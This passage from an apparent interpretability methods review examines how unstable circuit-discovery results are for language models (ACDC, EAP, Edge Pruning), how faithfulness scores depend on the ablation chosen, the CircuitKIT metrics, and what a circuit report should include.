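Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique circuit, and that the alternatives are all active when the model runs normally. The experiment supports the first claim, at least for circuits that only have to rank two names correctly, but the second is more doubtful. Removing A from the model leaves 93% of B's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing would give. If B were a complete second circuit for the task, the model should still succeed. Either the 96 edges it shares with A are essential, or B works only when the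 rest of the model is inactive.

They also ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The team takes this as evidence against a common core, but it looks more like evidence for a very small one. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and these 11 edges alone rank the names correctly more than 90% of the time.

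From the 11 edges, they extracted a three-edge circuit with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 is one of the heads that lower Mary's score. In the circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it must spread its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers John's score more and leaves Mary ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by using the head in a way the full model doesn't. Accuracy alone can't show this difference, but comparing attention patterns in the circuit and the full model would.

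The same paper shows how much standard methods vary when the experimenters change one setting:

- ACDC gave different circuits for the name task when it tested the heads within each layer in a different order. The circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run.
- EAP gave different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed, and the overlap shrank as the circuits grew.
- Edge Pruning gave different circuits from different random starting values. The lowest index between two runs was 0.340 when it minimised KL divergence, and 0.064 when its loss depended only on the right answer.

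The Edge Pruning result matters for the choice of target. Fewer circuits can reproduce the whole output distribution than can produce one right answer, so repeated searches with KL divergence agree more often. The drawback is that the circuits have to include components like N.

### Why faithfulness depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces everything outside the circuit. Seth and colleagues, who cite this work, say that changing the ablation can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

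Suppose component M adds 2 to Mary's logit, but only while component P signals that a name comes next. P sends the same signal on the original and contrast prompts. A circuit that includes M but not P gets a perfect score if the components outside the circuit take their values from the contrast prompt, because P's signal is still present. This result shows that M explains the difference between the prompts. If the outside components are all set to zero instead, M does nothing and the circuit fails, which shows that M can't work alone.

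CircuitKIT therefore reports six results instead of one:

1. **Patching:** the share of the gap between the two prompts that the circuit recovers when everything outside it takes its contrast value.
2. **Ablation:** the same share when everything outside is zero or an average.
3. **Stability:** the overlap between circuits from different random samples, and the correlation between their scores.
4. **Robustness:** how far the patching score changes with paraphrases, irrelevant added sentences and other contrasts.
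5. **Baselines:** the circuit's score compared with random circuits of the same size and with circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
6. **Generalisation:** the score on a related task divided by the score on the original one.

Seth and colleagues compared six discovery methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, using one random seed. The last column gives the share of the 15 best-known heads from the hand-traced circuit that appear among each method's top 15 components.

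| Method | Patching | Ablation (zero) | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| EAP-GP, a variant with an adaptive path | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 33% |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |

The three gradient methods tie for first on patching, but on ablation contextual decomposition scores highest and EAP-GP drops to fifth. Contextual decomposition found none of the known heads, since 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks. Hsu and colleagues had recovered nearly all the known heads with their own version, so CircuitKIT's implementation may partly explain the miss. ACDC scored low partly because the test forced its variable-sized circuits to a fixed size.

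The perfect patching scores are easier to reach because each circuit keeps 70% of the components. In Gemma-2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for the name task also scored 1.000 on patching, but its score was only 1.2 times that of a random circuit of the same size. Small circuits can beat random ones more easily, since a few hundred random edges will rarely form a path from input to output. A harder control would use random circuits whose edges do form such a path.

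In another test, the toolkit traced how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuses harmful requests. Patching the circuit recovered 85% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the score was −2.61, so the isolated circuit favoured complying with harmful requests, a reversal that a scale stopping at zero would not have shown.

### One question or two

Two different circuits are a sign of instability only if they were found for the same target, contrast and kind of prompt. Some of the checks change at least one of these.

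| What changes | Is it the same question? | What different circuits suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, starting values or order of testing | Yes | Instability in the search, or several routes in the model |
| Names or wording | Usually | Instability if the circuits work on each other's prompts, and separate mechanisms if they don't |
| Contrast prompt | Only if it removes the same information | Often, that each circuit handles different information |
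| Target | No | The expected result |

Component N supports both names equally, so it belongs in a circuit for choosing Mary over "the" but not in one for choosing Mary over John. This difference is no reason to distrust either circuit. The same is true of the difference between Palit and colleagues' probe and next-token circuits, which explain different signals. But when Edge Pruning gives two circuits for the same loss and prompts, the researcher can't present either as the only answer.

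Researchers can also change the question they are testing without noticing. Chen and colleagues removed the three core edges from the circuits they had found, and average accuracy on the full name task fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. New searches that banned these edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy. But when the team searched separately on prompts with each name order, still banning the three edges, they found circuits that worked and had less than 3.5% of the model's edges. They conclude that the model doesn't need the three edges. However, when the recipient always comes first, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name, without detecting which name repeats, so the separate searches may have tested an easier task.

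When it isn't clear whether two conditions pose the same question, the best guide is whether a circuit found on one also works on the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for arithmetic with three numbers also worked with two, but not the reverse. Failure in both directions is better evidence of separate mechanisms, provided that circuits found on two sets of prompts sampled from the same condition work on each other's prompts.

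### What to report

A report on a circuit should state:

- **Prompts:** how many there are, where they come from, which templates and name orders they use, how often the model answers correctly, and which prompts the researcher dropped.
- **Target:** the exact formula, the token position, and the answer and alternative tokens. For an internal signal, it should also give the layer, the direction or feature, and any threshold.
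- **Contrast:** the contrast prompt or other replacement, what information it removes, the direction of patching, and the target's value on both prompts.
- **Search:** the method, the type of node or edge, the size limit or threshold, the random seed, and anything held fixed, such as attention weights.
- **Scoring:** the ablation, whether scoring is edge-level or source-level, and at least one measure that the search didn't use.
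- **Repeats:** the number of runs, and the overlap between circuits from the same condition and from different ones.
- **Transfer:** how well each circuit works on the other conditions, in both directions.
- **Controls:** the scores of random circuits of the same size, and whether their edges connect.
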